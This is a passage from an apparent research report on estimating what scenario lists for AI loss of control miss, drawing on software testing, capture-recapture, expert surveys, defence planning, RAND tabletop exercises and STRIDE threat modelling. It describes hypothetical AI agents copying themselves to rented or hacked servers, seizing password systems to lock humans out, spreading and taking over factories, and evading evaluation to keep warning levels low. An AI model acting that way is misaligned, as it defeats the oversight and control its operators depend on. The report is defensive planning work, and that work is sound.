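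| System | 1 variable | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

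No failure needed more than six variables to trigger it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that if all failures involve t or fewer variables, testing every t-way combination is in some sense as good as testing everything. For example, a program with 34 on-off settings has about 17 billion configurations, but 33 tests can cover every 3-way combination of settings.

The "if" matters because nobody knows t in advance. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs, or more. Tests that included every pair did worse on train-control software in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), where they found an average of 52 per cent of the faults that researchers had planted. Tests that included every 4-way combination found only 60 per cent. Researchers had also planted the faults in the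 collision-avoidance study, which has the lowest 2-way figure in NIST's table. Planted faults may be harder to trigger than natural ones, or these kinds of control software may fail in more complicated ways.

NIST's finding probably doesn't carry over to loss of control. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, catastrophe requires six conditions to hold at once. If each condition is a yes-or-no question, six scenarios can include every pair of answers and still omit the one combination, out of 64, that leads to catastrophe. Software testers can also run a test to see whether the program fails, whereas someone has to judge whether a safeguard in a scenario would hold. Covering a pair of values means only that someone wrote a scenario containing both.

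Testers also get a warning when they have chosen their values badly. According to NIST, if the tests include every combination but parts of the program never run, the tester should revise the list of values. Scenario analysts get a similar warning only when they come across a case that fits no configuration, such as the four-minute lockout in the previous section.

### Two teams and the scenarios neither found

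Suppose one team writes 30 scenarios, a second team writes 24, and 18 appear on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different scenarios. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, can be used to estimate how many scenarios both teams missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

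The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 scenarios, which is 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the scenarios there are, then its 24 are 60 per cent of the total, and the total is 40. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ scenarios and share m, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

On this estimate, the teams have missed four scenarios and covered 90 per cent. Chance alone could easily shift the total by several scenarios, and the assumptions matter far more.

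Someone has to decide when two scenarios are the same to use the formula. One team may describe an agent that copies itself to rented servers, and the other an agent that copies itself to hacked ones. A strict judge who accepted 12 matches instead of 18 would estimate a total of 60, with 42 found and 18 missing. Estimated coverage would fall from 90 to 70 per cent even though the teams' work was the same.

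The formula also assumes that one team finding a scenario doesn't make the other team more likely to find it, and that no scenario is much harder to think of than the rest. Teams that share a frame violate both assumptions. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, 40 of which resemble stories both teams have read. The first team thinks of 75 per cent of these familiar scenarios and the second thinks of 60 per cent, independently of each other. Neither thinks of any of the other 60. On average, they will find 30 and 24 scenarios and share 18, as before, so the formula will again give 40, which is the number of familiar scenarios rather than the total. The teams will report 90 per cent coverage when they have found only 36 of the 100 scenarios.

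The STPA studies by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues show how this could happen. Each study lists six losses, and four of them match, so the formula gives 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 losses in total. The two studies found eight between them, so only one seems to be missing. But Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius's study and thank Mylius for comments, so the lists aren't independent. Both studies also chose the same system boundary, which excluded every loss that falls on society as a whole.

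Teams can also bias the estimate upwards by looking for different kinds of scenario. If one works on technical failures and the other on social ones, they may share only six scenarios, and the formula then gives 120. The same problem applies to the three methods that Carlucci and colleagues used on one coding agent, because they chose the methods to complement each other. With almost no overlap, the estimated total would be very large, but mostly because the methods were chosen to find different scenarios.

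A third team from another field can at least test whether the first two shared a blind spot. Suppose hospital managers and power engineers write 20 scenarios, and only five match any of the 36 that the AI researchers found. The capture-recapture estimate of the total number of scenarios is then 36 × 20 / 5 = 144. This may be too high, since the new team looked in different places, but a total of 40 would be hard to believe.

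### The chance that the next idea is new

Good-Turing estimation, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is another way to estimate what a scenario set misses. It needs only one group and a record of how often each scenario comes up. Suppose workshop members privately submit 60 proposals, and nine scenarios come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next proposal will be a new scenario is 9 / 60, or 15 per cent.

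This is because if we shuffle the 60 proposals and read them one at a time, the last will be new only if it is one of the nine that nobody else proposed. The chance of that is exactly 9 in 60. A sixty-first proposal from the same source should have nearly the same chance of being new.

The 15 per cent figure refers to proposals, not to scenarios, and people propose some scenarios far more often than others. The missing scenarios could therefore be two that come to mind fairly easily or 200 that hardly anyone would think of. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful they are.

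How the workshop is run can change the estimate a great deal. If people speak in turn, they tend to avoid repeating each other, so more scenarios come up only once and the estimate rises. The estimate falls if they copy the first speaker's examples. As with the two-team formula, it also depends on how finely the organiser distinguishes scenarios.

A shared frame makes this estimate too low as well. Ten researchers who have read the same few stories will repeat each other, and the organiser may correctly conclude that the group has nearly run out of ideas. But the 15 per cent would not apply if the next proposal came from someone outside the group, such as a nurse.

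### What researchers put under "other"

Neither formula accounts for how likely the missing scenarios are. Researchers can estimate this by asking experts to assign a probability to whatever a list leaves out. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent such a question to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five well-known scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios".

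On average, respondents gave 25 per cent to "other" and between 15 and 18 per cent to each named scenario. They therefore estimated that the five most prominent scenarios covered about three-quarters of the probability. Some respondents described what they had in mind for "other", and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. So somebody already knew part of what the named scenarios missed, and an analyst could have reduced that gap by asking people to write their ideas down.

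The 25 per cent estimate may be too low. The students and mechanics who saw a pruned fault tree gave "all other problems" much less than its share, and AI researchers may do the same. An even split among six options would also give each about 17 per cent, close to what the five named scenarios received, so the averages might reflect the pull towards equal shares that Fox and Clemen found. That pull can't be the whole explanation, because individual answers were far from even, with 77 per cent of respondents giving at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. The averages look similar partly because strong disagreements cancelled out.

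The "other" category also includes scenarios that an analyst of loss of control wouldn't count as missing from the list. At least a few of the scenarios respondents described were variations on the named ones. The definition of catastrophe also included cases in which humanity suffers because it uses AI too little, which Clarke and colleagues accept they should have made clearer. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is better evidence that experts thought the list was seriously incomplete than it is for the figure of 25 per cent.

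### Seventy-four lists with similar gaps

Comparing many published lists gives a rough idea of what each one leaves out. *The AI risk repository* sorts risks from 74 frameworks into 24 subdomains. In its 2026 version, the average framework covers eight subdomains, and the range is from one to 20. Average coverage was similar in 2024, when the repository had 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned 34 per cent of them and the most comprehensive covered 70 per cent, according to the news report *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024).

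Later frameworks tend to include and omit the same subdomains as earlier ones, so combining frameworks fills gaps more slowly than it would if the omissions were random. If each framework covered a random third of the subdomains, five frameworks would together include about 87 per cent of them, and each subdomain would appear in roughly 25 of the 74 frameworks. But AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer or have rights, appears in only two, and risks from the interaction of several AI agents appear in about five (7 per cent).

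The MIT AI Risk Repository team used a language model to rate a large collection of governance documents against the 24 subdomains, and AI welfare and multi-agent risks were again among the least covered. The gap in multi-agent risks matters for loss of control because many of the slow scenarios in earlier sections involve interactions between systems from several companies.

An even rarer subdomain could be missing from the repository altogether. If each framework had a 1 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that all 74 would omit it is 0.99⁷⁴, or about 48 per cent. The search rules make such an omission more likely, because the researchers excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk, and a new risk may well first appear in such a document. The researchers also revised their subdomains until they fitted the relevant risks already collected, so the good fit isn't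 evidence that the subdomains are complete.

The number of entries in a risk repository isn't much help in judging how many risks remain to be found, because an entry is a category as one document presents it, and many documents describe the same risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine more frameworks added about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to over 1,700, up from more than 700 in August 2024. The number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24 in the same period, so whether discovery has slowed depends on which count one uses.

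Peter Slattery, who leads the project, worried in an MIT CSAIL article that decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews may develop "collective blind spots". The repository works well for a company that has read only one framework, but it can do less about a gap that the frameworks share.

### Why ratings cannot reveal a twenty-fifth risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey that asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the repository's 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. After three rounds, the experts' average estimates gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further measures.

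These ratings have no equivalent of the "other" option in the 2021 survey. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, but they never divided points among the risks. An expert who was sure that the list omitted the most dangerous risk could have mentioned it in a written comment, but not in the ratings. The experts also chose their top three concerns from the same 24 risks.

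The experts can all agree on an incomplete list, so their agreement doesn't help estimate how much it misses. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin 2024, in Beard and Hobson's anthology) warns that the estimates in an expert survey "could be flawed in the same way". The Delphi method also deliberately shows experts each other's reasoning, which can clear up misunderstandings but makes their answers unsuitable for any calculation that requires independent sources.

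Even when a risk is on the list, the rating scale can fail to capture it. AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but the severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of which could happen to an AI system. Experts had to adapt the human rights column to rate it, and many found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures and caution that the low ratings don't mean the risk is unimportant. They also acknowledge that their categories "may omit or obscure certain outcomes". The financial scale had a gap too, since a loss of $50 billion fell between "severe" and "catastrophic".

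### Getting scenarios from outside the frame

Analysts who add a second team to look for missing scenarios have to choose between estimating the total number and finding new ones. An estimate requires two teams that search the same range of scenarios independently. A team that searches a different range is more likely to find something new, but its results would make the estimate unreliable. For loss of control, finding new scenarios is probably worth more, because a reliable count of the familiar ones has little use. Carlucci and colleagues say their methods are designed to make analysts' judgements open to inspection, not to eliminate them. Publishing both teams' lists, with the matches marked, would let readers inspect the disagreements too.

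In open-ended red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave without working from a list of expected failures. This can reveal behaviour that none of the testers had imagined. Red-teaming is a poor way to find slow or passive loss of control, because a week-long test can't show what happens after a company has relied on a system for years. Good-Turing estimates can also mislead if an organiser pays testers only for failures that nobody has reported. Testers will then avoid repeating known failures, so the share of failures reported only once will be high however many remain.

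Role-play is better suited to long chains of events. Participants might play a government minister, the head of an AI company and a rival country's security adviser, each responding to what the others do. This can produce a sequence of events that none of them would have written alone. Avin compares ways of exploring AI's future, including fiction, expert books, surveys and workshops, and considers participatory methods such as role-play perhaps the most promising, if they are realistic and draw on data. Fiction covers a wider range of possibilities, but it has to be entertaining and tends to portray AI with a body, which draws attention away from AI that exists only as software.

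Role-play organisers still choose the roles and the permitted moves. If nobody plays the public, passive loss of control may never come up. An organiser could measure what the exercise adds by asking participants to list scenarios privately before it starts and counting how many events in the game nobody had listed.

Language models can write far more scenarios than any of these groups, and analysts can measure the recall, novelty and diversity of what they produce. Recall is the share of an existing set of scenarios that the model produces without seeing them. Researchers have also measured the recall of STRIDE, a checklist for finding cybersecurity threats. Novelty is the share of the model's scenarios that the analysts didn't already have. To measure diversity, analysts can place the scenarios in a grid and calculate their t-way coverage, which would be low for a set of 500 stories that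 were all about leaked copies.

If a model was trained on the publications that contain the scenarios, high recall doesn't show that it could find unpublished ones, because it may be reproducing what it learned. A fairer test would use scenarios that were written after the model's training data ended and that it cannot look up. Two runs of the same model are also a bad substitute for two teams. Both draw on the same training, so their scenarios will overlap heavily, and the capture-recapture formula will give a misleadingly low estimate of how many are missing.

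Carlucci and colleagues used language models for all three of their methods. In the STPA, one model instance wrote the candidate loss scenarios and another sorted them into general patterns. In the FRAM analysis, a model also suggested ways activities might affect each other. They warn that this help "can skew which scenarios and patterns get considered" and doesn't guarantee full coverage, so they present the results as candidates instead of a complete list.

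The skew can enter at both stages of the STPA. The first instance may favour causes that are common in its training data, and the second may rewrite an unusual scenario to fit a familiar pattern. A reviewer can delete a bad scenario but can't notice one that the model never wrote. To measure the effect, a few analysts could write loss scenarios for some of the same commands before reading the model's drafts, then check which of theirs the model had missed.

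## Scenario practice in defence planning

Defence ministries buy ships and aircraft that stay in service for decades, so they have to prepare for wars they can't yet foresee. They can't write a scenario for every possible war, so many planners sort threats into a few broad classes and test their forces against examples of each. Others start from an existing plan and look for ways it could fail. Researchers now use similar methods to prepare for loss of control of AI, though without the past wars and known enemies that defence planners can study.

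### Threats to Norway in four dimensions

Rhyne, who helped develop the consistency check, created a planning method called field anomaly relaxation at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, a web guide, traces the name partly to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who saw society as a "field" of interacting forces, and partly to an engineering technique that filters out anomalies until a coherent set remains. According to *Futures Map*, groups check both pairs of values and whole configurations, then turn the remaining configurations into detailed scenarios with causes and key developments.

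*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) gives a complete example of the method's use in defence. Norway's chief of defence needed scenarios for a 2007 review, and a small group of experts set out to classify every external threat to the country's security. They asked who might threaten Norway, what that actor might want, how it might proceed and what means it might use.

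| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor | state; network; business enterprise; individual or individuals |
| Goal | regime change; political concessions; military exercise or intelligence gathering; economic gain |
| Method | control of the entire territory; control of part of it; denial of access to an area; symbolic use of force; peacetime operations; attack on infrastructure or the population; economic force; criminality |
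| Means | large-scale military force; limited military force; large-scale non-military force; limited non-military force; economic sanctions; other means |

The group chose the two extremes of each dimension as values and then filled in the middle. For "actor", the extremes were a state and a lone individual. Johansen took the criteria for good dimensions and values from a guide by Maria Stenström, published by Sweden's defence research agency. One criterion, that dimensions should be independent of each other, is stricter than Ritchey's advice to tolerate some overlap.

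The table has 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations and 176 pairs of values. The consistency check left 12 configurations, which the group merged into six classes.

| Class | Configurations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state seizes part of Norway with large forces to win political concessions |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state uses limited forces against Norwegian infrastructure |
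| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state imposes economic sanctions to change Norwegian policy |
| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network attacks the population |
| Criminality | 2 | A company breaks the law for profit |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A foreign state's forces gather intelligence nearby |

Planners use the classes to decide what the armed forces must be able to do. A strategic attack, for example, would require them to protect vital infrastructure and help allied reinforcements arrive. To work out how many troops or ships this takes, planners write specific cases within the class, each with its own timetable and direction of attack.

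### The invasion that one judgement removed

Johansen claims that the final set represents "every generic security challenge" to Norway. This claim depends on the group's exclusions. The group made a drastic one when it excluded the pair "state" and "control of the entire territory", because it thought that only Russia might attempt this and that Russia couldn't gather enough forces before Norway and NATO had a defence in place. The group also assumed that regime change requires control of the whole country, so excluding the pair also removed every configuration with regime change as its goal.

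Regime change appears in 192 of the 768 configurations. Most of these would have failed the check anyway because, for example, a company can't conquer Norway. Judging by the other marks in the table, reversing that single X would restore only one configuration, a full-scale invasion to overthrow the government. But that invasion is the worst threat the table covers, and the group removed it because of an estimate of one country's military strength.

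The assumption about regime change is also doubtful. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its forces advanced on Kyiv, apparently hoping to topple the government by taking the capital. In the Norwegian table, this would count as regime change through control of part of the territory, a combination the group had excluded.

Johansen recommends testing how the result changes when the judgements change. He also concedes that nobody can rule out scenarios outside the table, so his stronger claim is true only of threats that fit the four dimensions. Every actor in the table is a person or a human organisation, and every configuration includes a goal. An AI agent that had escaped from its owner would match no value under "actor", and passive loss of control would match none under "goal".

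British analysts have looked for omissions in a more modest way. Mathieson, Grenham and Miller (1996), in *Making the most of scenarios through study-specific characterisation*, describe a method for judging how well a range of scenarios addresses the issues raised by a particular study. The method could show, for example, that a study of air defence has no scenario with bad weather, but only if someone has thought of weather as an issue.

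### From named threats to capabilities

NATO countries spent the Cold War planning mainly against the Soviet Union. After it collapsed, they had to prepare for a wider range of challenges and moved from threat-based to capability-based planning. Capability-based planners ask what their forces should be able to do across many scenarios, instead of how to defeat one named enemy. Johansen points out that they still have to think about threats, because otherwise they couldn't tell which capabilities were worth having.

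The United States went through a similar change in homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. But the military had already held exercises in which aircraft were used as weapons, though those aircraft came from overseas. In a morphological table, these exercises would have the right value for the weapon but the wrong one for its origin.

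The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to make imagination routine, and even bureaucratic. Congress responded in part through the intelligence reform act of December 2004, which required the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for "red-team" analysis, in which analysts challenge their colleagues' conclusions.

Homeland security officials were meanwhile developing 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear explosion, the release of plague and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Officials used the set to work out which tasks governments would have to perform, and by 2007 they had a list of 37 target capabilities. Listing a scenario didn't guarantee readiness for it, as Hurricane Katrina showed when it overwhelmed the authorities in 2005.

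Presidential Policy Directive 8, issued in March 2011, led to a national preparedness goal that set out 31 core capabilities, such as search and rescue. Planners drew on a broader *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)* instead of the 15 fixed scenarios. The government published the first assessment in 2011 and updated it in 2015.

This approach offers some protection against omissions, because a capability that helps in many listed scenarios will probably help in some that nobody listed. A rescue team that has trained for earthquakes can also search a building after a gas explosion. But this protection fails if an unlisted event requires a capability that no listed scenario requires, or disables something that every plan relies on, such as the telephone network.

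The choice of scenarios also affects which capabilities look most useful. A capability that helps only against attacks could count as useful in up to 12 of the 15 scenarios, while one that helps only in natural disasters could count in at most three. These counts reflect what officials chose to write about, not how often each kind of disaster happens.

Loss of control may be a hard case for capability-based planning. If responding to a scenario requires nearly every capability at once, as it did for some scenarios in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, a government that lacks only one capability might be little better off than a government that lacks half.

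### Breaking the assumptions behind a plan

RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from an organisation's assumptions, meaning the assertions about the future on which its plans or current operations rest. An assumption is important if the plans would have to change significantly if it proved false, and vulnerable if something plausible could make it false within the planning period.

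Suppose an AI company plans to stop any misbehaving agent by cancelling its passwords. The plan assumes that no agent manages the password system. This is important, because the plan fails without it, and vulnerable, because a busy manager might give an agent that job. The method then has the company prepare in three ways:

- A signpost is a sign that the assumption is weakening, such as an agent's first request for administrator rights.
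- A shaping action helps to keep the assumption true. The company could forbid agents from managing passwords.
- A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. The company could keep emergency accounts on a separate system.

To find hedging actions, planners write a scenario in which the assumption has already failed. Here, that scenario would resemble the four-minute lockout that the five-dimension table couldn't describe. Planners could reach it by asking what happens when humans no longer control the passwords, even if they had never thought of "minutes" as a value for speed.

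Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) reports that a typical application of the method uncovers one or two important assumptions that the planners hadn't noticed. In late 2000, for example, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. The head of planning was surprised, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternative.

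Dewar argues that starting with the weightiest and most vulnerable assumptions gives greater confidence that the most important scenarios are included, though he doesn't claim that the method produces a complete set. Even the narrower claim is hard to test. Dewar and colleagues judge a planning method mainly by whether planners find it useful, but planners could be satisfied with a method that overlooks a disaster if that disaster hasn't happened yet.

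The method also needs a plan or an established way of working to examine. An AI company probably has a procedure for switching off an agent, but few governments are likely to have one for reversing a country's dependence on AI. Analysts could still examine what daily operations take for granted, such as the assumption that hospital staff could schedule surgery by hand.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a counterpart to signposts for AI, with indicators and five warning levels. At level 1, the indicators have been observed only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and not the product of an attempt to mislead. This is difficult to ensure for AI, because one of the institute's indicators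 is an AI system changing its behaviour to evade evaluation, and a system that did this well could keep the warning level low.

### Searching thousands of simulated futures

In scenario discovery, analysts look for the conditions under which a plan fails. They build a simulation, run it thousands of times with different values for its uncertain variables, and mark the runs in which the plan fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the conditions that many of those runs share. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the approach in 2010, using a renewable energy policy as their example, and RAND researchers later applied it to the US Air Force's mix of munitions.

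The usual algorithm begins with all the runs. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the range of one variable, choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. Analysts judge the result by two measures:

Coverage = failures that meet the conditions / all failures

Density = failures that meet the conditions / all runs that meet the conditions

This "coverage" is not the software testers' measure of the same name. In an invented example, a company simulates its procedure for stopping a runaway agent 10,000 times, and the procedure fails in 800 runs. The analysts consider three descriptions of the failures:

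| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval takes over an hour | 1,600 | 720 | 90% | 45% |
| Approval takes over an hour and there are more than 50 copies | 700 | 560 | 70% | 80% |
| Approval takes over four hours and there are more than 50 copies | 300 | 285 | 36% | 95% |

The first description includes most of the failures, but the procedure works in more than half of the runs that fit it. The procedure almost always fails in runs that fit the third, but that description leaves out nearly two-thirds of the failures. The analysts might choose the second as a compromise and then search the 240 failures it leaves out for another pattern.

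Analysts who use this method don't have to guess which combinations matter, as they do when they pick a few cells from a grid. But they still choose the model's variables. If the simulation has no variable for whether the agent controls the approval system, no run can fail for that reason, and a description with 100 per cent coverage would still omit that cause. The 8 per cent failure rate depends on the ranges the analysts chose to try, so it isn't a probability.

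A company could measure how long its managers take to approve a shutdown and use those times in such a model. It would have much less evidence about how an escaped agent would respond, so the method probably suits human procedures better than AI behaviour.

### Rehearsing a loss of control

Some AI researchers have borrowed from emergency planning because it deals with threats of uncertain nature and timing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and includes loss of control as one of its three scenarios for the US government. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

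*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found that governments and companies had no common way to analyse loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that companies write escalation procedures and practise them. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger.

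*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise simulating such a crisis, called "Robot Insurgency". About 50 people took part in all, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

In the exercise's opening scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had started to take over factories.

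The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They considered these responses incompatible, so they gave high priority to identifying the attacker quickly.

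They also looked for actions that made sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. This applies the reasoning of capability-based planning to uncertainty about the attacker.

Running the exercise four times was worthwhile. All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, but only one pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications this coordination needed. If RAND had stopped after one or two runs, secure communications might not have been on the list.

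The exercise was better at revealing missing capabilities than missing scenarios. The researchers had already decided that the loss of control would be active, fast and violent, so the participants had no reason to discuss gradually becoming dependent on AI. The capabilities that participants requested also might not work. Smith and colleagues plan to give future participants some of these capabilities, such as a way to identify an attacker quickly, and see whether they help.

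RAND researchers also intend to compare results across scenarios to find capabilities that are useful in several. The evidence so far that such capabilities exist is mixed. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a biological scenario in the same series, where the proposals included better disease surveillance and early warning. These partly resemble the rapid analysis demanded in "Robot Insurgency", but they don't provide a way to shut down compromised robots.

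*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the exercises, criminals exploited a fictional AI model that the government had backed, and then a rival developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

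Somani and colleagues had found the same lack of thresholds for loss of control. An agreed threshold may therefore be useful for both misuse and loss of control, although the two RAND studies share two authors and so aren't fully independent.

Other organisations have held exercises. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, along with signs of foreign interference. The Canadian think tank CIGI and the country's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. Coverage depends less on that total than on how many of the scenarios differ in more than their storylines.

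### Preparing without a known adversary

Defence planners can rule out scenarios using a kind of evidence that nobody has about a catastrophic loss of control of AI. The Norwegian group could name Russia as the only state that might try to conquer Norway, and could estimate the size of Russia's forces. Their judgement may have been wrong, but other experts could check it against Russia's equipment, exercises and past wars.

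Officials know something about how to deter a government, but they can't assume that the same threats would work on an AI agent. The participants in "Robot Insurgency" faced this problem when the rogue agents wouldn't communicate. They asked for an analysis of the AI's motives and psychology, rules of engagement for an opponent unlike any the United States had faced, and ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis.

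An army can also usually tell its own equipment from the enemy's. In a loss of control, the defenders may be using the system that has turned against them, or a close copy. In every run, some participants wanted AI to help defend against AI-enabled attacks. This could be essential against agents that act faster than people, but it could also give a rogue agent another system to compromise.

Passive loss fits the military model even less well because there is no attacker to identify, deter or defeat. Preparations that don't depend on there being an enemy are more promising. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates response (containing and neutralising an AI system) from resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to reduce the risk of catastrophe). Participants in all four runs of "Robot Insurgency" asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure.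 A country that could distribute food without AI would be safer from an escaped agent and could also switch off well-behaved systems it had come to depend on.

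## Threat modelling in cybersecurity

Attackers break into computer networks every day, so cybersecurity analysts have far more cases to learn from than people who plan for a loss of control of AI. The analysts keep catalogues of what intruders have done and use structured methods to work out what someone might do to a system that nobody has attacked yet. Researchers have tested how many threats people find with one of these methods, which gives a rough idea of how much a systematic search can miss.

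### Six kinds of threat for each part of a system

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: someone pretends to be another person or program.
- Tampering: someone changes data or software without permission.
- Repudiation: someone can deny having done something because no record proves it.
- Information disclosure: someone sees information they shouldn't.
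- Denial of service: someone makes the system unavailable to its users.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gains powers reserved for others.

Analysts begin with a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves between a system's users, programs and stored data. They then look up which kinds of threat apply to each part. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, reproduce the table that analysts use for this. Here it is applied to an invented example, a library website where readers reserve books:

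| Part of the system | Kinds of threat to consider | One possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | spoofing, repudiation | Someone reserves a book in a neighbour's name |
| Request from reader to program | tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Someone on the same network sees which book it is |
| Reservation program | all six | A reader gains a librarian's powers |
| Entry sent from program to list | tampering, disclosure, denial of service | The entry never arrives because someone has flooded the connection |
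| List of reservations | tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Someone moves their own name to the top |

That makes 2 + 3 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 17 combinations. A second list, with its own connection to the program, would add only six more. STRIDE also includes checklists of more specific threats, arranged as trees. The denial-of-service tree has 20 end points, including those in other trees it refers to. In a variant called STRIDE-per-interaction, analysts examine pairs of parts that exchange data instead of each part separately.

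### Working backwards from a goal

To draw an attack tree, analysts start with the attacker's goal and divide it into steps, using AND and OR as in a fault tree. Suppose a reader wants a popular novel before it is their turn. They could:

- persuade a librarian to make an exception, OR
- move up the reservation list, which requires them to
  - log in as a librarian, by guessing a password OR using an unattended computer, AND
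  - make the change before staff set the book aside for someone else.

This tree has three routes. None of the 17 STRIDE combinations leads to the persuaded librarian, because the data-flow diagram doesn't include librarians. But STRIDE could lead analysts to a prankster who wipes the whole list. The attack tree omits this attack because the prankster has a different goal.

### How many threats people find

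Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's online system that had no security controls. Two of the researchers listed the threats in STRIDE's checklists that applied to this system, then compared each team's report with their list.

On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but the team found only 36 per cent of the threats on the reference list (recall). The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, excluding the time spent writing them up.

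One team found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60. Excluding the best team, average recall was 29 per cent. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

Two later experiments used a home-monitoring system to compare the two variants of STRIDE. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, ran the comparison with 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with 45 students but didn't measure recall.

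| Study | Teams | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 81% | 36% | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 | 76% | 31% | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, single parts | 14 | about 60% | 62% | 4.35 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, pairs of parts | 13 | about 60% | 49% | 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, single parts | 12 | 40% | not measured | 2.5 |
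| Mbaka and Tuma, pairs of parts | 10 | 43% | not measured | 3.57 |

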